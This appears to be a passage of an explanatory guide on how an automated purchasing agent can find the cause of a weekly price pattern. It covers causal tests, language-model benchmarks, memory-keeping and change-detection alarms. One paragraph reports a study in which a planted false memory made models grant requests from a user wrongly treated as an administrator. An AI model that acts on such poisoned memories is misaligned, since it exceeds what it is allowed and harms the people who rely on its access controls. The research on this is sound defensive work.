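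On the holiday, the predictions of A and B differ by 21 on a single day, with an error rate of 4%. But this test works only if the holiday delays the delivery without affecting how the sellers set prices. If the people who set the prices also take Thursday off, they raise them together on Friday, and A also predicts 99 for Thursday. Comparing the supplier with a rival can fail in a similar way. If one wholesaler delivers to both on Thursdays, both may clear their stock beforehand, and their prices would jump together under B too.

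An agent that only has to choose next month's order day can stop after ruling out C, since Wednesday is best under both A and B. The difference between A and B matters before a long commitment, such as a one-year storage lease, because under B the agent should ask when the supplier's delivery contract ends.

Some differences aren't worth measuring. Suppose the agent wonders whether its order raises Wednesday's price by 3, from 102 to 105. This effect is one sixth of the 18 under C, so the agent would need 36 Wednesday orders to reach the same 6.7% error rate. But even if the effect is real, Wednesday would still be 15 cheaper than Thursday, so the agent would order on Wednesday either way.

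### What an agent can learn without experimenting

More detailed records can sometimes rule out a cause. Daily prices can't show whether the Thursday jump comes before or after the agent's order, but hourly prices can. If the price jumps at 8 am and the order arrives at noon, the order can't have triggered the jump unless the supplier anticipated it.

The economist Clive Granger turned time order into a statistical test in 1969. To test whether a series x helps to predict the price, an analyst fits two regressions:

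price on day t = a + b₁·(price on day t − 1) + b₂·(price on day t − 2) + … + error

price on day t = the same terms + c₁·(x on day t − 1) + c₂·(x on day t − 2) + … + error

If the second model fits significantly better, the c coefficients are unlikely to all be zero, and x is said to "Granger-cause" the price. Despite the name, the test shows only that past values of x improve a forecast of the price.

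A hidden common cause makes the test fail. Suppose a delivery arrives with probability 1/7 each day, and the price jumps whenever one does. The supplier emails a stock list the day before each delivery. Past prices alone always give a 1/7 chance of a jump tomorrow. Adding the emails makes the forecast perfect, because the price jumps the day after every email and never otherwise. The emails therefore Granger-cause the price, but an extra email would not make it jump, because the delivery schedule causes both. If the analyst adds the schedule to both regressions, the emails no longer improve the forecast, but the analyst can do this only if somebody recorded the schedule.

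The test can also miss a real cause. In the agent's original records, deliveries come every Thursday, so the price seven days earlier already predicts the jump. Delivery records don't improve that forecast, even if B is true.

An outside event can provide the missing variation if it changes one possible cause and leaves the others alone. The delayed holiday delivery is one such natural experiment, and BP's skipped price rises in Perth gave observers similar evidence.

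Causal discovery algorithms search more widely. They look for causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect, that fit the statistical relations among several variables. Suppose the supplier's deliveries and prices are related, but the relation disappears once the analyst takes the stock level into account. Three graphs fit:

- delivery → stock → price
- price → stock → delivery
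- delivery ← stock → price

The algorithm can reject delivery → stock ← price, in which deliveries and prices would be unrelated until the analyst took stock into account. It can't choose among the other three graphs. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and relations of this kind can separate them into at most 11 groups. Time order can help narrow the choice. If the delivery always comes before the change in stock, only delivery → stock → price remains.

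These results assume that no common cause is missing from the data. Under stronger assumptions, observation alone can identify a single graph. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Discovery Bench* that this is possible if all effects are linear and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. But this doesn't hold if the strength of each effect varies from case to case, as it does in the systems they built to test language models.

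A learner can sometimes infer a variable that nobody recorded. Ried, Eva and colleagues provided an early demonstration in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019). They gave a simple reinforcement learner 27 objects, labelled only by number, and six experiments, such as hanging an object from a spring or passing it near a compass. Each object had a hidden mass, charge and size. Each of these properties had three possible values and determined the results of two experiments. In each of 5 million rounds, the agent saw an object, predicted the result of one experiment and earned a reward if it was right.

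An agent could succeed by memorizing all 162 results, but one that has grouped the experiments by property needs only three results from a new object, one per property, to predict the other three. Ried and colleagues report that agents that had identified the hidden variables applied old knowledge to new experiences noticeably better. The task favoured the agents because the results had no noise and each experiment depended on exactly one property. The researchers also modified the agent's design to give it room to represent such variables.

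### How well do language models investigate causes?

To find a cause, an agent must run useful experiments and interpret the results correctly. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests only the second. Each of its 1,300 problems comes from a small system of yes-or-no variables. The model sees the results of several interventions and must write a logical rule for each variable that has causes within the system. A program then runs the rules on those interventions and on new ones.

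Batzoglou gave the models the causal order in some problems and hid it in others. The causal order is a list in which every cause comes before its effects. The table shows the models' results on the two main sets of 250 problems, along with those of a conventional program that searches for rules that fit.

| | Fits all training interventions, order shown | Fits all training interventions, order hidden | New interventions reproduced, order shown | New interventions reproduced, order hidden |
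|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 63% | 73% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 42% | 73% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 18% | 64% | 43% |
| Search program | 98% | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Most models did much worse with the order hidden, though GPT-5.4's results barely changed. When Batzoglou also hid which variables had no causes within the system, GPT-5.4 fitted all the training interventions in only 8% of problems.

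When the order was hidden, fewer than half of the GPT-5.4 rule sets that fitted all the training data also reproduced the results of every new intervention. The buying agent has the same problem with A, B and C. Batzoglou then added training interventions that ruled out every wrong alternative his searches had found. After that, every rule set that fitted the training data also passed every new test, but the models still produced such rule sets less often when the order was hidden.

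In other tests, the models choose the experiments. *Auto-Discovery-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Auto-Bench*) has the easiest conditions. In one task, a model changes the state of one "molecule" at a time, sees which others change, and proposes a graph of their connections. It may make up to twice as many interventions as there are molecules. GPT-4o succeeded in all 20 trials with three molecules, but in only 15% of trials with ten. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time with ten, after about 11 rounds on average.

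The results contained no noise, and the test ended as soon as a model proposed a correct graph, so the models never had to decide when they had enough evidence. The scoring also accepted any graph that correctly showed which molecules affected which, so a model could succeed without knowing whether one molecule affected another directly or through a third.

Causes that only work together are harder to find. Suppose the supplier cuts its price only when it has old stock and expects a delivery. A buyer who looked at stock alone, when no delivery was expected, might conclude that stock doesn't matter. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models handle such cases. Participants had to work out which of four objects could switch on a machine, and whether any one of them was enough or all were needed together. This gives 32 possible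 explanations, so no strategy can guarantee the answer in fewer than five on-or-off tests.

The study split 306 adults into three equal groups. One group chose its own tests, another watched recordings of those tests, and the third proposed tests but saw only the results of someone else's. When the machine needed all the right objects together, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the objects, compared with 45% of the observers. Only 12% of the proposers did, so planning tests was of little use to people who never saw the results.

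When adults chose their own tests, 34 of 51 found both the objects and the rule in this harder case, compared with 48 of 51 when any one object was enough. GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials of the harder case, and the other five models in between 1 and 15. GPT-5's success rate was higher than the adults', but its lead is less certain because the 24 trials were four repetitions of only six arrangements. The researchers stress that even strong models generally remain below the "top" humans, but they defined that group by its perfect scores, so the comparison with all 51 adults is fairer.

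Liu and colleagues asked 13 models to find the direct causes of an outcome from noisy data, with a limited budget for buying observations and experiments. To isolate a direct effect, an agent has to change one variable while holding the others fixed. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from such controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. When the experiments let the other variables vary, it did so in 9.

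When the same model designed its own experiments, it rarely controlled them. With a budget 125 times as large, its success rate rose from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables. A simple statistical procedure that runs one controlled experiment per variable succeeded in 299 of 300 trials on the standard budget. Written instructions helped three other models run controlled experiments, but those models still found the right causes in only 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra found the right causes in every case without the instructions.

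Liu and colleagues trace 94.5% of all the models' errors to experimental design. Part of this figure follows from their method, since a model that never tests a variable has no result to misread. Their task is also stricter than the buying agent's. By ordering on Wednesday, the buying agent measures the total effect of changing the order day, whatever the intermediate steps, and that total effect determines the bill.

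The task in *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a business problem. An agent has 15 experiments to repair a failing production system with about 25 controls, and must also explain the failure. GPT-6 Astra gave both a working repair and a correct explanation in 43% of 54 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. No model repaired more than 6% of the cases with two independent causes. Across all 12 models, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation, so even when agents can experiment, they often find a repair without learning why the system failed.

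A simple program repaired 51% of the systems by ranking the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then testing them. GPT-6 Astra repaired 53%. The program kept all its data, whereas the agents had to rely on their own notes and on code to recall earlier results. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its rate of correct repairs and explanations rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

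Conventional methods also did better in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), which scored how well a method recovered the arrows of a causal graph, penalizing both missing and false arrows. A standard discovery algorithm that also chose interventions scored 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for random graphs. The algorithm tended to leave arrows out, while the language models proposed too many. The researchers present these figures as a check on the benchmark's difficulty, so the scores are weak evidence about the models' general ability.

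### Testing a plausible story

A language model can also suggest a cause without running an experiment. If asked why a price is low every Wednesday, it may answer that suppliers clear old stock before a Thursday delivery, which is B. General knowledge about shops makes this a reasonable guess, but it is still a hypothesis about this supplier, and the model would give the same answer if A were true.

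Good results on familiar examples don't show that a model can discover causes. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 could complete well-known causal graphs almost perfectly after seeing part of the benchmark data, which suggests that it had memorized them. The paper argues that memorized facts can still save scientists time when they draw up a graph. In ACED, the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random so that familiar names would be unreliable guides to it. The causes of a real supplier's prices aren't assigned at random, so general knowledge should help an agent decide which ones to test first.

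To test an explanation, the agent has to derive a prediction from it that could prove wrong. Suppose the trial order has ruled out C, and the agent is 90% confident in B, the stock clearance. A holiday then delays the delivery to Friday but doesn't change the sellers' pricing. The Thursday price should be 99 if B is correct, and 120 if A, the joint price rise, is correct. A price of 118 is about 142 times as likely under A as under B, so observing it should reduce the agent's confidence in B from 90% to about 6%.

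The agent should write down its prediction before it sees the price. Otherwise, a language model could explain the 118 by adding that the supplier must have received an early delivery. That might be true, but it is a new claim, which the agent can check against the delivery records. A vaguer story, such as "market conditions are soft in midweek", predicts no particular price for the holiday, so no price could count against it.

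Asking the model for a rival explanation may be more useful than asking for the most likely one. In a separate part of ReplaySCM, Batzoglou gave models a set of rules that fitted the training data and asked for a different set that fitted equally well, along with an experiment to distinguish the two. With the order hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95% of these problems, but it found fitting rules in only 11% of the same problems when it started from the data alone. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 84%, compared with 62% from the data alone. However, most of the successful alternatives were small changes to the rules supplied. A model given the stock-clearance story might therefore offer another version of it, such as clearing shelf space instead of old stock, and not mention the sellers' joint price rise.

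## How should an automated system act while the cause is unknown?

The buying agent can save money before anyone knows why Wednesdays are cheap, as long as it assumes the pattern may stop. It should record what it doesn't know, limit what it can lose, keep checking prices on other days, and decide in advance what to do if the pattern breaks. Some decisions require knowing the cause, and the agent should find it before making them.

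### Writing down an unexplained pattern

"Prices are lowest on Wednesdays, so order then" is a poor note because it looks like a law. A better record would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Cause unknown: in eight ordinary weeks, Wednesday's average price was 18 below Thursday's (standard error 3) |
| Search | The agent compared all 21 pairs of weekdays |
| Possible causes | Joint price rise, stock clearance, the agent's own order (not yet tested) |
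| Last checked | The date of the latest price that the agent compared with the pattern |
| Permitted use | Orders of about 70 units from this supplier, with no long commitment |
| If it fails | The alarm limit and the fallback rule |

Language models tend to drop such limits when they condense text. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries, written by models from 2025 or earlier, with the original texts. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. The most common change turned a statement about a specific number of cases into one about a whole category. For example, "in eight weeks, Wednesday was cheaper" would become "Wednesdays are cheaper". Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies didn't help.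 The benchmark *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) uses the category "authority upgraded" for memories that lose their qualifications and become plain facts or standing rules.

When an agent records a pattern, it should say in the same sentence that the cause is unknown. In small constructed tests for *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a false memory that a user was an administrator. When the memory stated this flatly, every model wrongly granted 81% of the user's requests. When the sentence also said that the claim was "recorded but never verified", the rate was 1% or less. A separate "unverified" label was much less reliable, and two models ignored it in a similar test. An instruction to distrust the memory made the models refuse to decide even when the memory was right. Giving the models a second source to check worked best. For the buying agent, that source could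 be the supplier's current price list.

The date on a saved pattern should show when the agent last checked the pattern, not when it last saved the file. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested small open models on conflicts between old and current information. Showing sources and dates raised accuracy from 37–49% to 72–95%, and deleting the outdated entry raised it to at least 95%. But while the largest model never followed an outdated note that was plainly old, it always did so in the hardest test, where the note looked newer than the correct information. Software that puts a new date on the Wednesday rule whenever it reorganizes its notes could cause the same mistake.

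The agent should also keep the daily prices themselves. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that lessons condensed from shopping tasks became less useful as the agent processed more tasks, while the raw records remained useful.

Listing the possible causes helps the agent to recognize relevant news. In *STALE* (2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues tested whether models notice when new information invalidates an old memory without directly contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work, later mentions a broken leg, and then asks for a commuting plan. The best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Similarly, a message that the supplier has hired a new haulier doesn't mention Wednesdays, but the change could end the pattern if the cause is B, the stock clearance.

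*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and stores each candidate explanation with a probability. The aim is to prevent mistakes such as recording that a service has failed, never trying it again, and so never finding out that the fault was temporary. When an observation supports a candidate with strength e, the method raises its probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − e). With p = 0.5 and e = 0.4, the result is 0.7. Another cheap Wednesday fits A, B and C equally well, so it should leave their probabilities unchanged, but this formula would raise all three. The buying agent should instead compare how likely each observation is under each cause.

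### Limiting what the rule can cost

Before the agent commits, it should work out what it would lose if the pattern ended tomorrow. It would lose little on a weekly order that it can move, but on the one-year storage lease at 500 a week it could lose 710 a week for 52 weeks, or 36,920. One cautious limit is never to stake more than the rule has already saved, so that the agent can't end up worse off than if it had always ordered on Thursdays. If the rule saves 1,260 a week, the agent could sign the lease after 30 weeks of successful Wednesday orders.

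A reversible arrangement can be worth a higher price. Suppose the warehouse also offers storage at 600 a week that the agent can cancel after any week. Assume, as before, that a break has the same unknown probability every week and that all values are equally plausible at first. After n weeks without a break, the chance that the pattern lasts another m weeks is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Over the next year, after comparing each arrangement with Thursday orders, the expected results are:

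| Weeks of unbroken records | Fixed lease at 500 | Cancellable storage at 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Loss of about 12,200 | Gain of about 10,400 |
| 200 | Gain of about 30,900 | Gain of about 30,300 |

These figures ignore noise and assume that the agent cancels the flexible storage after one bad week. Flexibility turns an expected loss into a gain when the record is short, and it costs only about 600 a year when the record is long.

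### Keeping some orders on other days

If an agent sees only the prices it pays and always orders on Wednesday, it will learn nothing about prices on other days. If Sunday's price fell to 90 while Wednesday's stayed at 102, it would miss a further saving of 840 a week, and its bills would look normal.

Standard learning methods have the same weakness. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* that a method that quickly settles on the best option rarely tries the others, so it is slow to notice when one of them improves. Their procedure tries every option in turn at regular intervals. When it detects a change in any of them, it discards all its past results and starts learning again. This would keep the buying agent from averaging new prices with 200 weeks of obsolete ones.

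The agent could buy 7 of its 70 units on a different day each week, rotating through the six days other than Wednesday. The average price on those days is 112.5, so the 7 units would cost 73.5 more a week than on Wednesday, about 6% of the saving from Wednesday orders. Moving the whole order one week in ten would cost the same on average but provide a tenth as many prices. Testing C would still require moving the full order, because 7 units may be too few to affect the price.

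If the supplier posts its prices every day, the agent can check them without buying. The extra orders are also unnecessary if every option changes at the same time, as *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) notes. Under A, if the joint price rise moves, all seven prices change, so Wednesday's price alone would reveal it. But an agent that relies on this is assuming something about the cause.

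### An alarm for the Wednesday price

Suppose the agent raises an alarm whenever Wednesday's price is above 114, two standard deviations above its usual average of 102. If nothing has changed, the alarm will go off about once in 44 weeks, a 2.3% chance each week. If the jump moves to Wednesday, Wednesday's average becomes 120, and the alarm has an 84% chance of going off in the first week.

The agent could instead wait for two consecutive prices above 114. False alarms would then occur about once every 1,976 weeks, or 38 years. The agent would have a 71% chance of catching the move within two weeks, and the average wait would rise from 1.2 weeks to 2.6.

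The better rule depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If it only checks the other days' prices, false alarms do almost no harm and the single-price rule is better. If it makes a disruptive change of plan after each alarm, waiting for a second high price may be worthwhile.

Both rules rely on the estimated average of 102 and standard deviation of 6. If the true average is 104, a false alarm comes about every 21 weeks instead of every 44. Two high prices in a row would also be more common than calculated if something such as a shortage kept prices high for several weeks.

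The agent's designer should also test the alarm on artificial price changes. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that the detection test in MASTER, a widely applicable method, doesn't trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion steps.

### Adding up small deviations

A slower change may never produce a very high price. If other buyers gradually move to Wednesday, for example, its average might rise from 102 to 108. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until together they become convincing. Each week, the agent calculates

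S = max(0, previous S + price − 105),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 30. The 105 is the usual price plus half of the rise of 6 that the agent wants to detect. Subtracting it makes S tend to fall in normal weeks, and the zero stops old low prices from hiding a new rise. In this invented run, the average rises after week 2:

| Week | Wednesday price | Price − 105 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −1 | 0 |
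| 2 | 99 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 107 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 113 | 8 | 15 |
| 6 | 103 | −2 | 13 |
| 7 | 112 | 7 | 20 |
| 8 | 109 | 4 | 24 |
| 9 | 106 | 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 111 | 6 | 31 |

The alarm comes in week 10, although no price exceeded 114. S has been above zero for eight weeks, so the agent can estimate the new average as 105 + 31/8, or about 108.9. If the Tuesday price is still 105, Tuesday is now the better day to buy.

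The next table compares the average number of weeks before each alarm. The cumulative-sum figures come from *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, and are converted here into prices. They are for a detector that responds to both rises and falls. One that responds only to rises would have about half as many false alarms.

| True Wednesday average | One price above 114 | Two in a row above 114 | Cumulative sum |
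|---|---|---|---|
| 102 (no change) | 44 | 1,976 | 465 |
| 105 | 15 | 239 | 38 |
| 108 | 6.3 | 46 | 10.4 |
| 114 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 120 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum catches small rises much sooner than the two-in-a-row rule and large ones about as fast, but gives more false alarms. The single-price rule is the fastest throughout, but it gives a false alarm most years. After switching to a new day, the agent can start S at 15 instead of zero, in case the switch was a mistake. According to the same chapter, this shortens the average wait for a rise of 6 from 10.4 weeks to 6.35 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

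*A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) combines a cumulative-sum alarm with a learner that starts over when the alarm goes off.

### What to do after an alarm

The agent should choose its fallback in advance. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five language models in a grid game with hidden rules and changing conditions. The four stronger models completed between 22% and 50% of the games, depending on the grid size. Some agents kept their early hypotheses and didn't adjust after conditions changed. The games also had noisy observations and other difficulties, so the changing conditions explain only part of the failures.

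Going back to Thursdays is a weak fallback, because it saves only 210 a week if the jump has moved to Wednesday. It is better to use the fixed threshold described earlier and buy as soon as the price is 110.6 or less. Without noise, an agent that follows this rule and starts looking on Thursday pays at most 108 under A or B, whichever day the jump has moved to. This fallback still relies on the pattern of prices falling gradually after each jump, but not on the weekday.

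A more formal approach keeps several possible changes in mind. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of its surroundings. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after each observation. In the causal version in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, the model also represents which variables affect which, and the belief covers the shift as well as the state, as described earlier. After each action and observation, the new probability of state s′ and shift σ is proportional to

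O(s′, o′) × Σₛ b(s, σ) P(s′ | s, a; σ).

Here b is the old belief, a is the action, and P gives the chance of moving from state s to s′ under that shift. O is 1 if the observation o′ fits s′ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the buying agent gives a 90% probability to no shift, 5% to a jump on Monday and 5% to a jump on Wednesday. It then sees a Wednesday price of 116. The average Wednesday price would be 102, 114 and 120 under these three possibilities, so their probabilities become about 40%, 32% and 27%. The agent can use these probabilities to compare order days, which it couldn't do with the alarm alone. If it had to choose next week's order day on this evidence alone, it would expect to pay 110.8 on Wednesday, 108.1 on Tuesday and 107.3 on Sunday. It should choose Sunday, even though "no shift" is still the most likely single possibility.

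The method can't distinguish shifts that produce the same data. In the paper's example, someone alters a fair coin so that heads comes up three quarters of the time. They could have turned half of the tails into heads, or all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The agent needs a causal model and a list of possible shifts, and it will never consider a shift that isn't on the list. The update assumes one unknown shift that stays in place, whereas Perth's price jump moved several times. The paper proves its results mathematically but reports no experiments.

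### When to find the cause first

A cautious agent can use an unexplained pattern for small, repeated decisions. It should establish the relevant part of the cause before acting if any of these is true:

- The commitment is large or hard to undo, because an alarm can't recover money already committed.
- The decision affects how people are treated, because the treatment may have produced the pattern and a mistake can harm them.
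- The order is large enough to move the price, because the records then describe prices that the agent won't get.
- The agent wants to use the pattern in a new market, where a different process may set the prices.

A driver can choose a fuelling day without knowing what causes the price cycle, because one driver's purchase doesn't move the price, a mistake costs a few dollars, and the driver can change days the following week. A driver who moves from Perth to Sydney should check the local cycle before choosing a day.

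The storage lease doesn't pass. A trial order can deal with C, but the agent should also ask whether anything due within the year could end the pattern. Under B, if the supplier's delivery contract ends in ten weeks and the delivery day then changes, the lease loses 22,220. The agent could avoid that loss by phoning the supplier first. If it can't find out, it should take the cancellable storage.

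Before a hospital uses the triage rule to send pneumonia patients with asthma home, it needs good evidence about the effect of sending them home, though not a complete account of why pneumonia kills. Monitoring would be a terrible way to find out. Suppose the hospital sends 20 of these patients home and stops if four or more die. With the invented death rates used earlier, 5% in intensive care and 20% at home, it would expect four deaths instead of one, and would still have a 41% chance of not stopping.

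### Can monitoring replace explanation?

One possible objection is that an agent with a good alarm doesn't need to know the cause, since explanations can be wrong and an alarm can work without one. The Perth case partly supports this. The low-margin explanation did not predict the change in 2015, but an alarm could have caught it after a few expensive purchases.

Monitoring works when failures are visible, frequent and do little damage. The buying agent gets a bill every week and can afford a few bad orders. A firm that buys once a year may need several years to detect a modest change, even with the same alarm. If a better price appears on a day the agent never checks, its bills won't show the missed saving.

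An alarm also can't respond to a change before it happens. Under B, even if the supplier announces that its delivery will move to Monday, an agent that relies on the alarm has to pay 114 on Wednesday at least once, and has only a 50% chance each week of noticing the change.
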